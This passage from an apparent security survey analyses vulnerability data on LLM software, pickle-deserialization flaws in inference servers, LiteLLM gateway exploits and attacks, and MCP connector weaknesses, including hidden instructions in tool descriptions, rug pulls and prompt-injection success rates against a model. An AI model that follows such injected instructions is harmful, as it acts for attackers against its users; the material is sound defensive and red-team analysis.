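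Huntr chooses which projects to pay for, so hunters have much less reason to test the rest. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports 230 open-source components among huntr's targets, from deep-learning frameworks to basic computing libraries.

Bug hunters paid per accepted report will tend to favour listed projects that are easy to install and quick to search. A chat interface usually runs on a laptop, while an inference server may need an expensive graphics processor and some hours of setup. This could produce much of the gap between front ends and servers even if their code were equally insecure, though neither study measured how long hunters spent on each project.

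Ma and colleagues drew their own data from huntr's list, arguing that the list is diverse and that components with bounties have practical security relevance. They concede that they may have missed components from elsewhere. Their argument justifies using the list to study what LLM flaws look like, which was their purpose. It is weaker support for ranking components, because hunters may not divide their time evenly across even a varied list.

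The types of flaw may also reflect bounty hunting. Path traversal, in which a program lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder, accounts for 130 of Wang and colleagues' 529 flaws (25%). Testers can check for it quickly and repeat the check on other products. In the 295 GitHub advisories, the general type for path traversal appears only 18 times (6%). The narrower subtypes, which make up 87 of Wang and colleagues' 130, are not among the advisories' ten most common types. The two datasets also cover different software and periods, so bounty hunting is only one possible explanation.

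An older study, *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), measures this kind of distortion more directly. Using data up to January 2023, the researchers collected the official CVEs for five neural network frameworks, then searched each project's code history for security fixes that had no CVE. After reviewing the results by hand, they counted 3,049 vulnerabilities. The last column below divides each framework's total by its lines of C, C++ and Python code.

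| Framework | Official CVEs | All flaws identified | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 407 | 2,154 | 0.73 |
| OpenCV | 35 | 563 | 0.40 |
| PyTorch | 1 | 217 | 0.11 |
| Caffe | 0 | 70 | 1.05 |
| Keras | 0 | 45 | 0.23 |

TensorFlow has 407 times as many official CVEs as PyTorch. When flaws found in the code history are included, it has ten times as many flaws in total and less than seven times as many per line of code. Caffe has no official CVEs, but including the code history gives it the highest density of flaws of the five projects. TensorFlow was the only one that kept its own list of security advisories, so its developers in effect made it look worse by reporting its flaws properly.

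Even the corrected figures may make TensorFlow look worse than it is. Lai and colleagues used its advisories to test and tune their search terms, so the search was probably best at finding flaws described the way TensorFlow's developers describe them. The terms also included "crash" and "overflow", which match some repairs that other analysts would call ordinary bug fixes.

Nobody has published a similar correction for Wang and colleagues' table. One test would be to compare component shares among the 348 huntr reports with those among the 181 flaws from other sources. If front ends led by as much in the smaller group, the bounty explanation would be much weaker. Until someone does this, the table is good evidence that front ends and operations tools contain many flaws, but it doesn't reliably show that servers and gateways contain few.

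### The same mistakes in different places

Weakness types vary less between sources than components do. The earlier version of Wang and colleagues' study sorts the 529 flaws by cause as follows.

| Cause | Flaws | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Poor control of a resource | 242 | A server unpacks an uploaded archive and lets it write files anywhere |
| Failure to neutralise input or output | 133 | A program runs text as a command |
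| Poor access control | 65 | A user can act beyond their role |
| Errors in calculation or exception handling | 14 | A division by zero crashes the program |
| Other | 75 | |

The paper's breakdown doesn't quite match these totals. The types under resource control add up to 226, and those under access control to 76. The causes rank in the same order with either set of figures.

Resource control is a broad category. Besides path traversal, it includes 27 cases of unsafe deserialization, the weakness behind malicious pickle files, and 25 cases of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker chooses.

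The GitHub advisories contain 99 weakness types, and none dominates. The most common, code injection, appears 24 times. Code injection, two forms of command injection, SQL injection and cross-site scripting (a script that runs in another user's browser) are related, and together they appear 95 times. Because one advisory can have several types, these five cover at most 32% of the advisories. The comparable category in Wang and colleagues' data is 25%. Unsafe deserialization is 7% of the advisories and 5% of Wang and colleagues' flaws.

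*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* concludes that LLM software has inherited established weaknesses and shows no new kind of coding error. The evidence is strong, although an analyst who must choose from a catalogue of existing types will nearly always find one that fits. The conclusion is still useful to a red team because an experienced web-security tester already knows how to find most of these flaws and can begin without knowing much about machine learning.

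To describe how attackers reach the flaws, the same researchers labelled a random 100 of the advisories with OWASP's ten LLM risks, allowing more than one label each:

- supply chain, 44 advisories
- excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act), 20
- prompt injection, 18
- disclosure of sensitive information, 17
- unbounded consumption of resources, 17
- improper output handling, 12
- data and model poisoning, 7
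- weaknesses in vector storage, 1

The top label, OWASP's supply-chain category, is less informative than it looks. It covers risks from compromised models, data, tools and dependencies, and nearly any open-source LLM package is a dependency of something. The annotators paired it with 37 different weakness types, including command injection and missing authentication. The label mostly indicates that the fault was in surrounding software rather than in a model.

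The order of the next four labels is also unreliable. In a sample of 100 from the 260 eligible advisories, a share near 20% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so excessive agency could easily rank below prompt injection in the full set.

Of the 100 advisories, 37 had more than one label. Prompt injection appeared with excessive agency in ten advisories and with improper output handling in ten, and seven had all three labels. In those seven, hostile text reaches the model, the program fails to check what the model writes, and a tool with too much power acts on it. A tester who examines each component separately could miss such a flaw, because the damage depends on all of them.

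### How often the model takes part

In the later version of their study, Wang and colleagues classify 81.5% of the 529 flaws they studied as traditional and 18.5%, or about 98, as specific to LLMs. That share depends heavily on how "LLM-specific" is defined. For example, loading a malicious model file is a risk specific to machine-learning software, but the attack succeeds before the model generates any text.

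Ma and colleagues use a stricter test. They count a flaw as "LLM-in-the-loop" only if exploiting it requires the model to do something, such as write code, choose a tool or produce output that another program trusts. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in huntr's 230 components, and five researchers independently traced how each attack worked. Only 116 were related to LLMs, and 41 met the test.

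In 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, a program runs code or expressions that the model wrote. In seven, it runs a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model triggers an action through a tool. The remaining seven involve displaying or parsing the model's output. One of the 20 was in Langroid, a framework for building agents. An attacker could get the model to write an expression that could run commands on the host computer when a data-analysis library evaluated it.

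Forty-one out of 2,888 is 1.4%, but that percentage is misleading because many of huntr's targets are general computing libraries that never call an LLM. The 116 is also surprisingly low, given that Wang and colleagues found 348 flaws in LLM infrastructure through huntr alone, in a shorter period. Ma and colleagues may have applied a narrower test than their definition suggests, perhaps because they needed flaws with patches and working tests for a benchmark of automatic repair. They also excluded cases with insufficient evidence from the 41, so 41 is a minimum.

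The share is also low in other datasets. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced the models, datasets and code libraries that LLM applications depend on. Its dataset contains 1,229 vulnerabilities. Ma and colleagues checked these and found only 11 in which the model was a necessary step. Many of the rest are in ordinary libraries, in records going back to 2008. The 18% for prompt injection in the GitHub sample is much higher, probably because that sample included only packages connected with LLMs and drew on newer reports, from a time when more software let models use tools.

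The flaws that need a model are unusually severe, with 21 of the 41 (51%) rated critical. With so few cases, the true share could be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The paper gives the excess over other LLM-related flaws as 15.5 percentage points in one place and 28.8 in another. The share also reflects a selection effect, because a model's own misbehaviour seldom gets a CVE, so the record contains the severe cases and omits most of the mild ones.

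Model-mediated flaws are a small share of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities but deserve a larger share of a red team's time. They tend to be in code that a tester can identify in advance, wherever a program executes a model's output, uses it in a query, displays it or acts on it.

### Newer and larger counts

Estimates of the number of AI vulnerabilities vary widely because researchers disagree about what to count. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) identified 180 that directly affect components of the LLM supply chain, while *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security vendor Trend Micro, counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs.

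Trend Micro's subcategories overlap, which limits how far its dataset of 6,086 CVEs can update the ranking of components. The subcategory totals add up to 8,204, so the average CVE appears in about 1.35 of them. For example, a flaw in a tool that both serves and monitors models could count towards two. The subcategories can show how many CVEs affect an area, but not how the total divides between components. The severity data is also incomplete, because only 3,257 of the CVEs have a score. Trend Micro reports that 48.9% of those are high or critical.

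An up-to-date count matters because the rate of reporting has changed. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a review with co-authors at NIST, that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities across all software more than doubled in 2026, while AI agents were becoming able to find flaws on their own. A growing share was rated high or critical, and severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code were found several times more often than before. Age and a clean record are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they were in 2024. If automated tools search servers as readily as chat interfaces, the gap between the two in the older data may narrow.

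Of these datasets, only Wang and colleagues' gives a full breakdown by component, and it reflects what bounty hunters found in the software of 2023 and 2024. A count of flaws, however accurate, also leaves out how many copies of each program attackers can reach. The inference server Ollama had only 8 of the 529 flaws, yet it was one of three projects that accounted for over nine-tenths of the vulnerable services Wang and colleagues found on the public internet.

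## Inference servers and model gateways

Wang and colleagues recorded few flaws in inference servers and gateways, but their data end in 2024. Since then, researchers have examined both more closely, and attackers have broken into some. Most of the flaws have familiar causes, such as running untrusted code or failing to check a user's role. They can do unusual damage here because an inference server handles many people's requests at once and a gateway holds the credentials for many models.

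### How a message becomes code

A large model may need several graphics processors or even several machines, so an inference server often consists of many processes that send each other messages. Much of this software is in Python, and a quick way to send a Python object is to pickle it. The pickle format, which also makes some model files dangerous, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can include calling a function chosen by whoever writes the message. The receiving process makes the call while reading the message, before any later check can reject it. JSON holds only plain values such as text, numbers and lists, so reading it does not trigger such calls.

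A server that unpickles messages from anyone who connects to its network port has a serious flaw, because a stranger can run code on it without a password. Pickle does little harm between two processes that nobody else can contact.

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes how the security company Oligo found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a messaging library with a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference servers, some of which had copied it. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both. The table shows how each project had responded by November 2025.

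| Software | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

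These repairs differ in strength. Replacing pickle removes the cause, while NVIDIA's check keeps strangers out as long as its key stays secret. vLLM changed which engine runs by default, so an installation that still uses the old engine may still have the flaw. A count of CVEs from that time would miss the last two rows. Oligo sells software that detects this pattern, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but the patches from four projects support its main finding.

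The same mistake has appeared repeatedly in other software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it in a part of vLLM that shares stored results between machines. LightLLM had it in February 2026, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026). SGLang had it in a module for multimodal generation (Averlon's *CVE-2026-3059*) and in a backup system for models whose parts run on different processors (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890*, 2026).

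VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* explains that LMDeploy's server checked each message's type only after unpickling it, by which time any code in the message had already run. An outsider could also choose the address from which the server collected these messages, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*. Version 0.16.0 fixes the flaw.

Two vulnerability records for KTransformers describe a scheduler that accepts ZeroMQ messages on every network interface. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), from April, covers versions up to 0.5.3, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), from July, covers versions up to 0.6.3. They may describe the same flaw, still present several releases later.

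Severity ratings for these flaws depend partly on what the rater assumes about the network. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates another pickle flaw in vLLM as moderate because Red Hat's products keep vLLM's machines on an isolated network by default. The rating holds only if customers keep that default, which a red team can check by trying to reach the port from elsewhere in the company. Ratings also differ for the original Llama Stack flaw, for which The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of 6.3 and 9.3.

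With Red Hat's, that makes 12 records in eight projects, 11 of them from after 2024. For comparison, Wang and colleagues found 28 flaws of every kind in model serving and inference for 2023 and 2024. The number of root causes behind the 12 records is debatable. The copied files share one, but LightLLM uses a different messaging channel, so its developers may have made the same mistake independently. A tester can find both copied and independent mistakes by searching an engine's code for places where it unpickles data from the network. Features that spread one model's work over several machines are a good place to start, since they account for five of the eight records outside Oligo's list.

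Attackers can run code on some servers without using pickle. LMCache stores intermediate results so that inference servers can reuse them. According to the vulnerability aggregator vuln.today, versions up to 0.5.5 run any Python script that someone on the network sends to a particular web address (CVE-2026-107204, dated 7 October 2026). The developers evidently meant it to run scripts there, but they did not require the sender to log in.

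### When users share a server

An inference server generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To keep its processors busy, it works on many requests together in a batch. It also keeps a store, called the KV cache, of intermediate results for text it has already processed. If two requests begin with the same text, such as a company's system prompt, the server can reuse the saved results. When a request ends, another request takes over its memory. The server must therefore track which memory belongs to which request, and a mistake can make one user's answer depend on another user's requests.

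Bugs in inference engines often do not cause a crash. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled resolved bug reports from five engines and classified 929 bugs by hand. More than 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or slow responses. Symptoms and causes were distributed similarly across the engines, with correlations above 0.5, so a bug in one engine is a reasonable hint about where to look in another.

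The study covers bugs of all kinds, many of which may be useless to an attacker. It also can't show which engine has the most bugs, because the researchers sampled a larger fraction of reports from projects that had fewer. vLLM has 31% of the sampled bugs, but it had 48% of the reports from which the sample was drawn.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer built to find faults that arise when requests overlap. A fuzzer generates many test inputs, keeps the ones that cause odd behaviour and varies them further. Conventional fuzzers usually vary the content of a single input, whereas GRIEF varies a timetable of requests, including when each one arrives, which ones share their opening text and which ones the user cancels partway. During each run, GRIEF monitors response times, memory use and activity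 in the KV cache.

An unexpected answer does not always mean that the server made a mistake. When two tokens are almost equally likely, tiny rounding differences can change which one the model produces. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious timetable under controlled conditions and finds the first position, p, where the new output differs from the original. It then calculates

Δ = L(y′ₚ) − L(yₚ)

Here L is the logarithm of a token's probability in the replay, yₚ is the original token and y′ₚ is the replayed one. If the original token is still among the likeliest candidates and Δ is small, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near tie. Otherwise, the original token was unlikely in the clean replay, so a server fault is a more plausible explanation.

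The researchers ran eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and SGLang, using a small model so that requests would finish quickly. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the engines' developers confirmed. Two had received CVEs when the paper was written. The totals in the paper's table add up to 13, and the paper does not explain the difference.

| Type of failure | Findings | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
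|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers tested one of the corruption bugs by giving a larger model school maths problems. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggers the bug, ten times in each condition. The correct answer to one problem, about baby clothes, is 87. The model gave that answer every time when the problem ran alone. When the problem ran alongside the trigger, the model left out one of the numbers and answered 63 every time. Its responses were still fluent, and the server reported no error.

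The bug does not appear to pass one user's text to another. The researchers tried three unrelated texts in the triggering request, and the corrupted answers were the same for all three. Elsewhere, the paper describes the wrong value as copied from another request, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The bug therefore harms integrity more than confidentiality, and the researchers do not assume that an attacker can choose the victim or the wrong answer.

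The slowdown test on vLLM had a larger effect. Eight clients first sent ordinary requests, of which 3,618 completed normally, and a typical request received its first token in 12.1 milliseconds. Then another client began sending one valid but unusually demanding request at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Speeds recovered once that client stopped. The operating system had been repeatedly pausing the single process loop that drives all clients' requests, so vLLM's own scheduling could not restore fairness.

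GRIEF also found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes. The crash occurs when several kinds of valid request arrive close together, some using adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model). The server keeps answering other requests for a while before it fails, so its logs look normal until just before the crash.

These are strong results for such short campaigns, although the eight hours do not include the time spent building the tool. A test that sends one request at a time would miss all three faults. The faults matter most where customers who do not trust each other share a server, and much less where one team has a server to itself. The results cover only two engines, and limits on each user's requests could make the attacks harder.

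A flaw in Ollama could expose other users' data. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), an attacker could supply a model file labelled as containing more data than it did. While converting the file, Ollama would read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory and copy that memory into the new model. The attacker could then have the server upload the model elsewhere. The copied memory might contain secret keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The language Ollama is written in normally prevents such reads, but Ollama's developers had used a feature that bypasses the protection. Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw.

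The security company Cyera, which named the flaw "Bleeding Llama", adds that engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools such as Claude Code, so the output of those tools also passes through the server's memory. A leak from an inference server can therefore expose source code or customer contracts that nobody deliberately stored there.

### What a gateway puts in one place

Besides the suppliers' keys, a LiteLLM gateway may hold its own master key, records of the keys it issues to applications, and the login details for its database (Microsoft, 2026). An attacker who obtains these can run up bills on several accounts, use models in the company's name, and read the gateway's configuration.

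Moving keys into a gateway can make a company much more likely to lose all of them at once, even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose a company has ten applications, each holding a tenth of its keys, and each has a 5% chance of a break-in over a year. The company can expect to lose 5% of its keys. If it moves them all to a gateway that also has a 5% chance of a break-in, the expected loss is still 5%, but the chance of losing every key at once is now 5% too. With separate applications and independent break-ins, that chance would be about one in ten trillion. A gateway therefore needs considerably stronger defenses than the applications it serves to make up for the larger possible loss.

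LiteLLM has had several flaws that let ordinary users gain administrator privileges. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes one in a feature for testing a tool connector before saving it. Some connectors are programs that run on the gateway's machine, so the test settings include the command that starts them. LiteLLM accepted these settings from anyone with a valid key, including low-privilege users, and ran the command with its own privileges.

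Researchers at Horizon3.ai then showed that an attacker might not need a key. LiteLLM handles web requests with Starlette, a general-purpose framework, and a Starlette flaw called BadHost could let an attacker bypass the login check. Together, the two flaws let someone without a key run commands on the gateway. Brandefense, a security vendor, points out that the US National Vulnerability Database scores them separately, at 8.8 and 6.5. Neither score reflects their combined effect. A count of flaws in LiteLLM's own code would also leave out BadHost.

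In October 2026, Check Point published details of two more flaws. The first let any user, even one with read-only access, change the gateway's central settings. An attacker could then replace the administrator's credentials and make the gateway run outside code, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. The second let a user choose where the gateway sent its requests. The gateway attaches a supplier's key to its requests, so a user could collect the key by having a request sent to their own server.

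LiteLLM 1.83.9 fixes both flaws. Version 1.83.7 had fixed the earlier connector-test flaw by restricting the feature to administrators. If ordinary users could still gain administrator access until 1.83.9, that restriction may have been easy to get around. A tester who checks each fix separately could miss this.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway*, Christopher Jess of the software-security company Black Duck calls the Check Point findings "familiar application security failures". A tester with no knowledge of machine learning can look for them by logging in as the least privileged user and trying every administrative function.

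### How much of this software is open to the internet

Wang and colleagues searched the public internet for LLM software and found 63,243 services. They concluded that 45.6% of them had a remotely exploitable flaw. The vulnerable services were concentrated in fewer projects than the flaws were. Ollama and two other projects accounted for over 90% of the vulnerable services, while ten projects accounted for about half of the flaws.

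Estimates from security companies are harder to interpret. The Ollama memory leak probably affects more than 300,000 servers, according to The Hacker News, nearly five times the number of services that Wang and colleagues found across all the projects they scanned. The estimate may include servers that outsiders cannot reach, and Ollama may also have spread since the earlier scan.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports on the public internet by searching for the distinctive bytes they send when a connection opens. This method identifies the messaging library but not the program using it. Lumelsky says some of the ports clearly belonged to working inference servers, but others may have belonged to unrelated software, or to programs that never unpickle messages. Cyera and Oligo both sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to publish large numbers. All such scans can also count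 researchers' decoys as real servers.

Some of this exposure comes from default settings. Ollama's API requires no login by default, which does little harm on a laptop that accepts connections only from itself. If someone opens it to the internet without adding a login, strangers can use its models and processors without exploiting any coding flaw. CVE assigners may not assign CVEs to documented defaults like this, so CVE counts can miss one of the easiest ways in. A red team can find this exposure in minutes by listing the open ports and trying each service without credentials.

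A gateway that outsiders cannot reach may still accept requests from hundreds of employees and dozens of applications, and any of their keys would have been enough to exploit the connector-test flaw. A tester should therefore try to reach each service from the internet, from an ordinary employee's account, and from a machine that runs one of the company's AI applications.

### What attackers have done

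CISA added LiteLLM's connector-test flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited on 8 June 2026, and gave US federal agencies until 22 June to address it. Help Net Security reported that this was the second publicly disclosed LiteLLM flaw to be attacked within a month. At the time, no details of the attacks were public, and nobody had confirmed that attackers were also using BadHost.

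Microsoft described three break-ins in August. In the one involving LiteLLM, it thinks the attackers probably exploited the gateway's exposed interface, and the evidence is consistent with their having used the two chained flaws. They first searched the gateway's settings for keys and passwords and sent what they found to their own server. They then installed a disguised cryptocurrency miner and removed competing miners. With the stolen database login, they copied the tables that hold model configurations and the keys the gateway had issued. They also added their own login key so they could return.

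The second break-in involved RAGFlow, which answers questions using a company's documents. The attackers altered the code that runs when someone enters a supplier's key so that it also sent the key to them. An administrator who noticed the theft and replaced the keys through RAGFlow could have sent the attackers the new ones too. The attackers did not install a miner. Microsoft could not tell which flaw had let them run code.

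In the third case, attackers broke into Kestra, which runs automated workflows, probably through a flaw that let them bypass its login. Kestra is designed to run commands, so they could create a workflow that ran whatever commands they chose. Kestra also had access to Docker, the software that managed other programs on the same machine, and the attackers used it to read those programs' settings. They installed a miner there too.

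SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a similar case from the security company Darktrace. On 12 June, a cloud machine named "LiteLLM-Proxy" showed signs of mining cryptocurrency. It had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, which made it far more valuable to an attacker than its processing power alone would. Attackers commonly mine cryptocurrency on hacked servers to make money, and some may not realise what else the server can access.

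Honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks, provide broader but less detailed evidence. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that over 90 days, decoys run by the cloud-security company Wiz attracted sustained attacks on LiteLLM, MCP servers, LangChain, the chat interface OpenWebUI and several other tools. The attackers stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency, ran commands and tried prompt injection.

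This is good evidence that attackers target gateways, but it does not show that attackers prefer them to other components. Microsoft described three cases without saying how many similar systems remained safe. Wiz's decoys included several kinds of software, and a decoy can only attract attacks on whatever it imitates. Microsoft, Darktrace and Wiz also sell protection against such attacks.

Attackers can also steal keys without finding a flaw in the gateway's code. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index, from which developers normally install it. Brandefense mentions another LiteLLM release in October that carried a program for stealing credentials, but this claim comes from a single vendor. Testing the gateway's functions would not reveal this kind of attack, so a red team would need to check where the company gets the software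 and how quickly it installs new releases.

Microsoft recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit and keeping suppliers' keys in a dedicated secret store. The first step of the LiteLLM attack would have yielded less if the suppliers' keys had been kept out of the gateway's settings. But the gateway must still retrieve the keys to use them, so an attacker who controls it may be able to retrieve them too. Spending limits still help in that case, provided the supplier also enforces one.

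### Why a short list of flaws can still mean high risk

An attacker needs only one working flaw to break into a component, so the chance of a break-in rises more slowly than the number of flaws. Suppose a component has n flaws and there is a chance p that attackers successfully exploit any given one within a year. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

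In Wang and colleagues' data, the chat front end AnythingLLM had 49 flaws, while all the gateways together had 10. If each flaw independently has a 10% chance of leading to a break-in, the overall chance of a break-in is 99% for AnythingLLM and 65% for the gateways. If each flaw has a 1% chance, the overall chances are 39% and 10%. In these examples, AnythingLLM has almost five times as many flaws but is only one and a half to four times as likely to suffer a break-in. The 10% and 1% values are invented, and real flaws differ widely in how easy they are to exploit.

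With these figures, the gateway is the greater risk if a break-in there does more than one and a half times as much damage as one at the front end (for p = 10%), or more than four times as much (for p = 1%). A gateway that holds every supplier's key could easily exceed the lower threshold and might exceed the higher one. However, the front end may be the greater risk if it stores years of confidential conversations and the gateway belongs to a small company and holds a single key with a low spending limit. A component with few recorded flaws can therefore carry much of a system's risk, depending on who can reach it and what it holds. A red team can often establish both in the first hours of a test.

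## Tool connectors and plugins

A company may run only one or two gateways but dozens of tool connectors, often written by different teams. Wang and colleagues' data predate the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so we can learn little from them about the connectors in use today. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a May 2026 scan that found more than 21,000 MCP endpoints on the public internet. Several teams have since looked for flaws in MCP connectors and flagged anywhere from about 1% to 86% of them.

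### One call, step by step

In MCP, the AI application is the host and the tool connector is the server. A client inside the host manages each connection. With the STDIO transport, the client starts the connector as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. With the HTTP transport, the connector runs as a web service, often on another machine.

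Users usually install connectors from a package registry or a marketplace that lists MCP servers, and a malicious package can get in at this stage. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted a test entry from the company's researchers. The entry contained no real malware, according to Xakep, a Russian security magazine. The test shows that most of these marketplaces vet submissions poorly, but it did not measure how many malicious connectors they list.

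When a session begins, the client requests a list of the connector's tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Markdownify, a connector with a tool that converts web pages to text. The model receives the tool's description, which says that the tool needs a web address, but not its code. A malicious connector can therefore give a tool a misleading description or hide instructions in the description.

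A connector can also change a tool after the user has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. Padilla's testing program, Corvus, checks for this by requesting the tool list, requesting it again in the same session about 30 seconds later or after a tool call, and comparing the results. This test would miss a change made the next day, so a red team should also compare the current list with the one the company approved.

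The model then chooses a tool and writes its arguments, such as the address of the page to convert. An attacker who can influence the prompt may be able to influence the arguments too. Shi and colleagues tested this with 792 malicious prompts aimed at known connector flaws. With no added defence, 57% of them succeeded against GPT-4o, now an old model. The rate fell to 0.04% when they added a specific warning to each tool's description and made the model review its planned calls. Without the review, even a warning about the wrong type of flaw reduced the rate to 10%, compared with 22% for a general warning, so including a warning may matter more than whether it is accurate.

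None of this helps if an attacker can contact the connector without going through the model. The connector should check who is calling, but MCP makes OAuth, a standard login system, optional. Akamai, a cloud and security company, found that a connector for the Apache Pinot database accepted HTTP requests from anyone who could reach it. The connector checked only that each query began with "SELECT", so a stranger could read any table. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. The developers later added OAuth as an option, but the weak query check remained.

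Injection flaws enter at the next step, when the connector passes the arguments to a back-end service such as a database, a command interpreter or a website. For example, Markdownify originally checked only that the web address was not empty, so an attacker could make it fetch pages from a private network. The developers added a filter for private addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could get around it.

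Akamai found a subtler mistake in the connector for Apache Doris, another database. The connector checked users' identities and validated their queries, but it did not validate the database name that came with each query. It placed that name in front of the query, so an attacker could put commands in the name. The validator examined only the first part of the combined text.

The harm from an injection flaw depends on the connector's credentials. If a connector only needs to read sales figures but its account can also delete them, an attacker who exploits the flaw can delete them. Akamai notes that the MCP specification leaves such choices to developers. An over-broad credential in one company's configuration would not normally get a CVE, so a tester has to look for it directly.

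Finally, the connector returns a result, which the host adds to the model's next prompt, along with any injected instructions it contains.

### Why the measurements differ

Akamai reviewed official connectors, and Padilla tested running ones. Shi and colleagues collected reports of known flaws, as did *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026). *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned source code.

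| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 of 640 connectors confirmed on the public internet in July 2026 | Automated test requests, then manual checks | 68 vulnerabilities |
| Akamai | About 300 official connectors | AI-assisted review of how they reach back-end services | Flaws in 3 projects |
| Shi and colleagues | CVE records up to February 2026 and issue reports from 100 popular projects | Manual review of reports | 53 vulnerabilities in 45 connectors |
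| He and colleagues | 119 CVE records that matched a search for MCP | Manual filtering | 24 vulnerabilities, 11 of them in connectors |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python connectors with more than 100 GitHub stars | Automated code analysis | 191 connectors with at least one finding |

The 86% comes from Kumar and colleagues, whose tools produced 15,962 findings, or about 84 for each connector that had any. They do not estimate how many of these are false alarms. They used a language model to draft 54 of the search queries and refined them until they ran without errors, but a query that runs without errors can still flag safe code. Missing authorisation accounts for 30% of the findings, though some of the connectors flagged for it may run only on their user's own machine, where a separate permission check would add little.

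The three projects in which Akamai reported flaws are about 1% of its sample, but Akamai calls them representative of a broader problem, so it may have found flaws in others. It also concentrated on how connectors communicate with back-end services, so it could have missed other kinds of flaws. The true share of official connectors with flaws could therefore be well above 1%.

Padilla's study gives the best evidence about connectors that strangers can reach, because it tested running software and a person checked the results. It found roughly one vulnerability for every six connectors audited. The share of connectors that are vulnerable may differ, because each advisory concerns a software package and several connectors may run the same package.

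The automated results were much more numerous. Corvus flagged 38 connectors for command injection and 47 for suspect tool descriptions, among other problems. Excluding missing or weak authentication, its category counts total 275, but some connectors are counted more than once. Padilla treats the automated counts as estimates and the 68 as verified.

Even verification can leave doubt about what an attacker could obtain. In one published case, Padilla asked a connector to contact an internal service that can supply cloud credentials. The connector took 11.9 seconds to respond, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere. The delay suggests the connector tried to reach the service, but does not show that an attacker would have obtained credentials.

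Padilla found that 91.8% of the audited connectors lacked OAuth. The sample probably overstates the problem, because it leaves out connectors that rejected every test request. But even if all 226 unaudited connectors used OAuth, 59% of all 640 connectors would still lack it. Padilla also writes that testing covered only connectors that required no login, which is hard to reconcile with the 34 audited connectors that used OAuth.

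A connector without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token. In the one scan that counted connectors whose tools required no credential, Padilla found 106 of 464 (23%). Across all 640 connectors, 687 tools appeared to offer shell commands without a login, though a few connectors with many such tools could account for much of that total.

Neither Shi and colleagues nor He and colleagues can estimate how common flaws are, because both teams started with reports of known flaws. Their counts also depend heavily on which records they included. Shi and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP", got 116 records and judged that 35 concerned open-source MCP servers. He and colleagues, whose search ended in the same month, started with 119 CVE records and accepted only 11 as server flaws, excluding records that mentioned MCP only in passing or had incomplete information.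 "MCP" also has unrelated meanings in chip packaging and Linux drivers, which explains why both teams discarded most of their search results.

### What the flaws have in common

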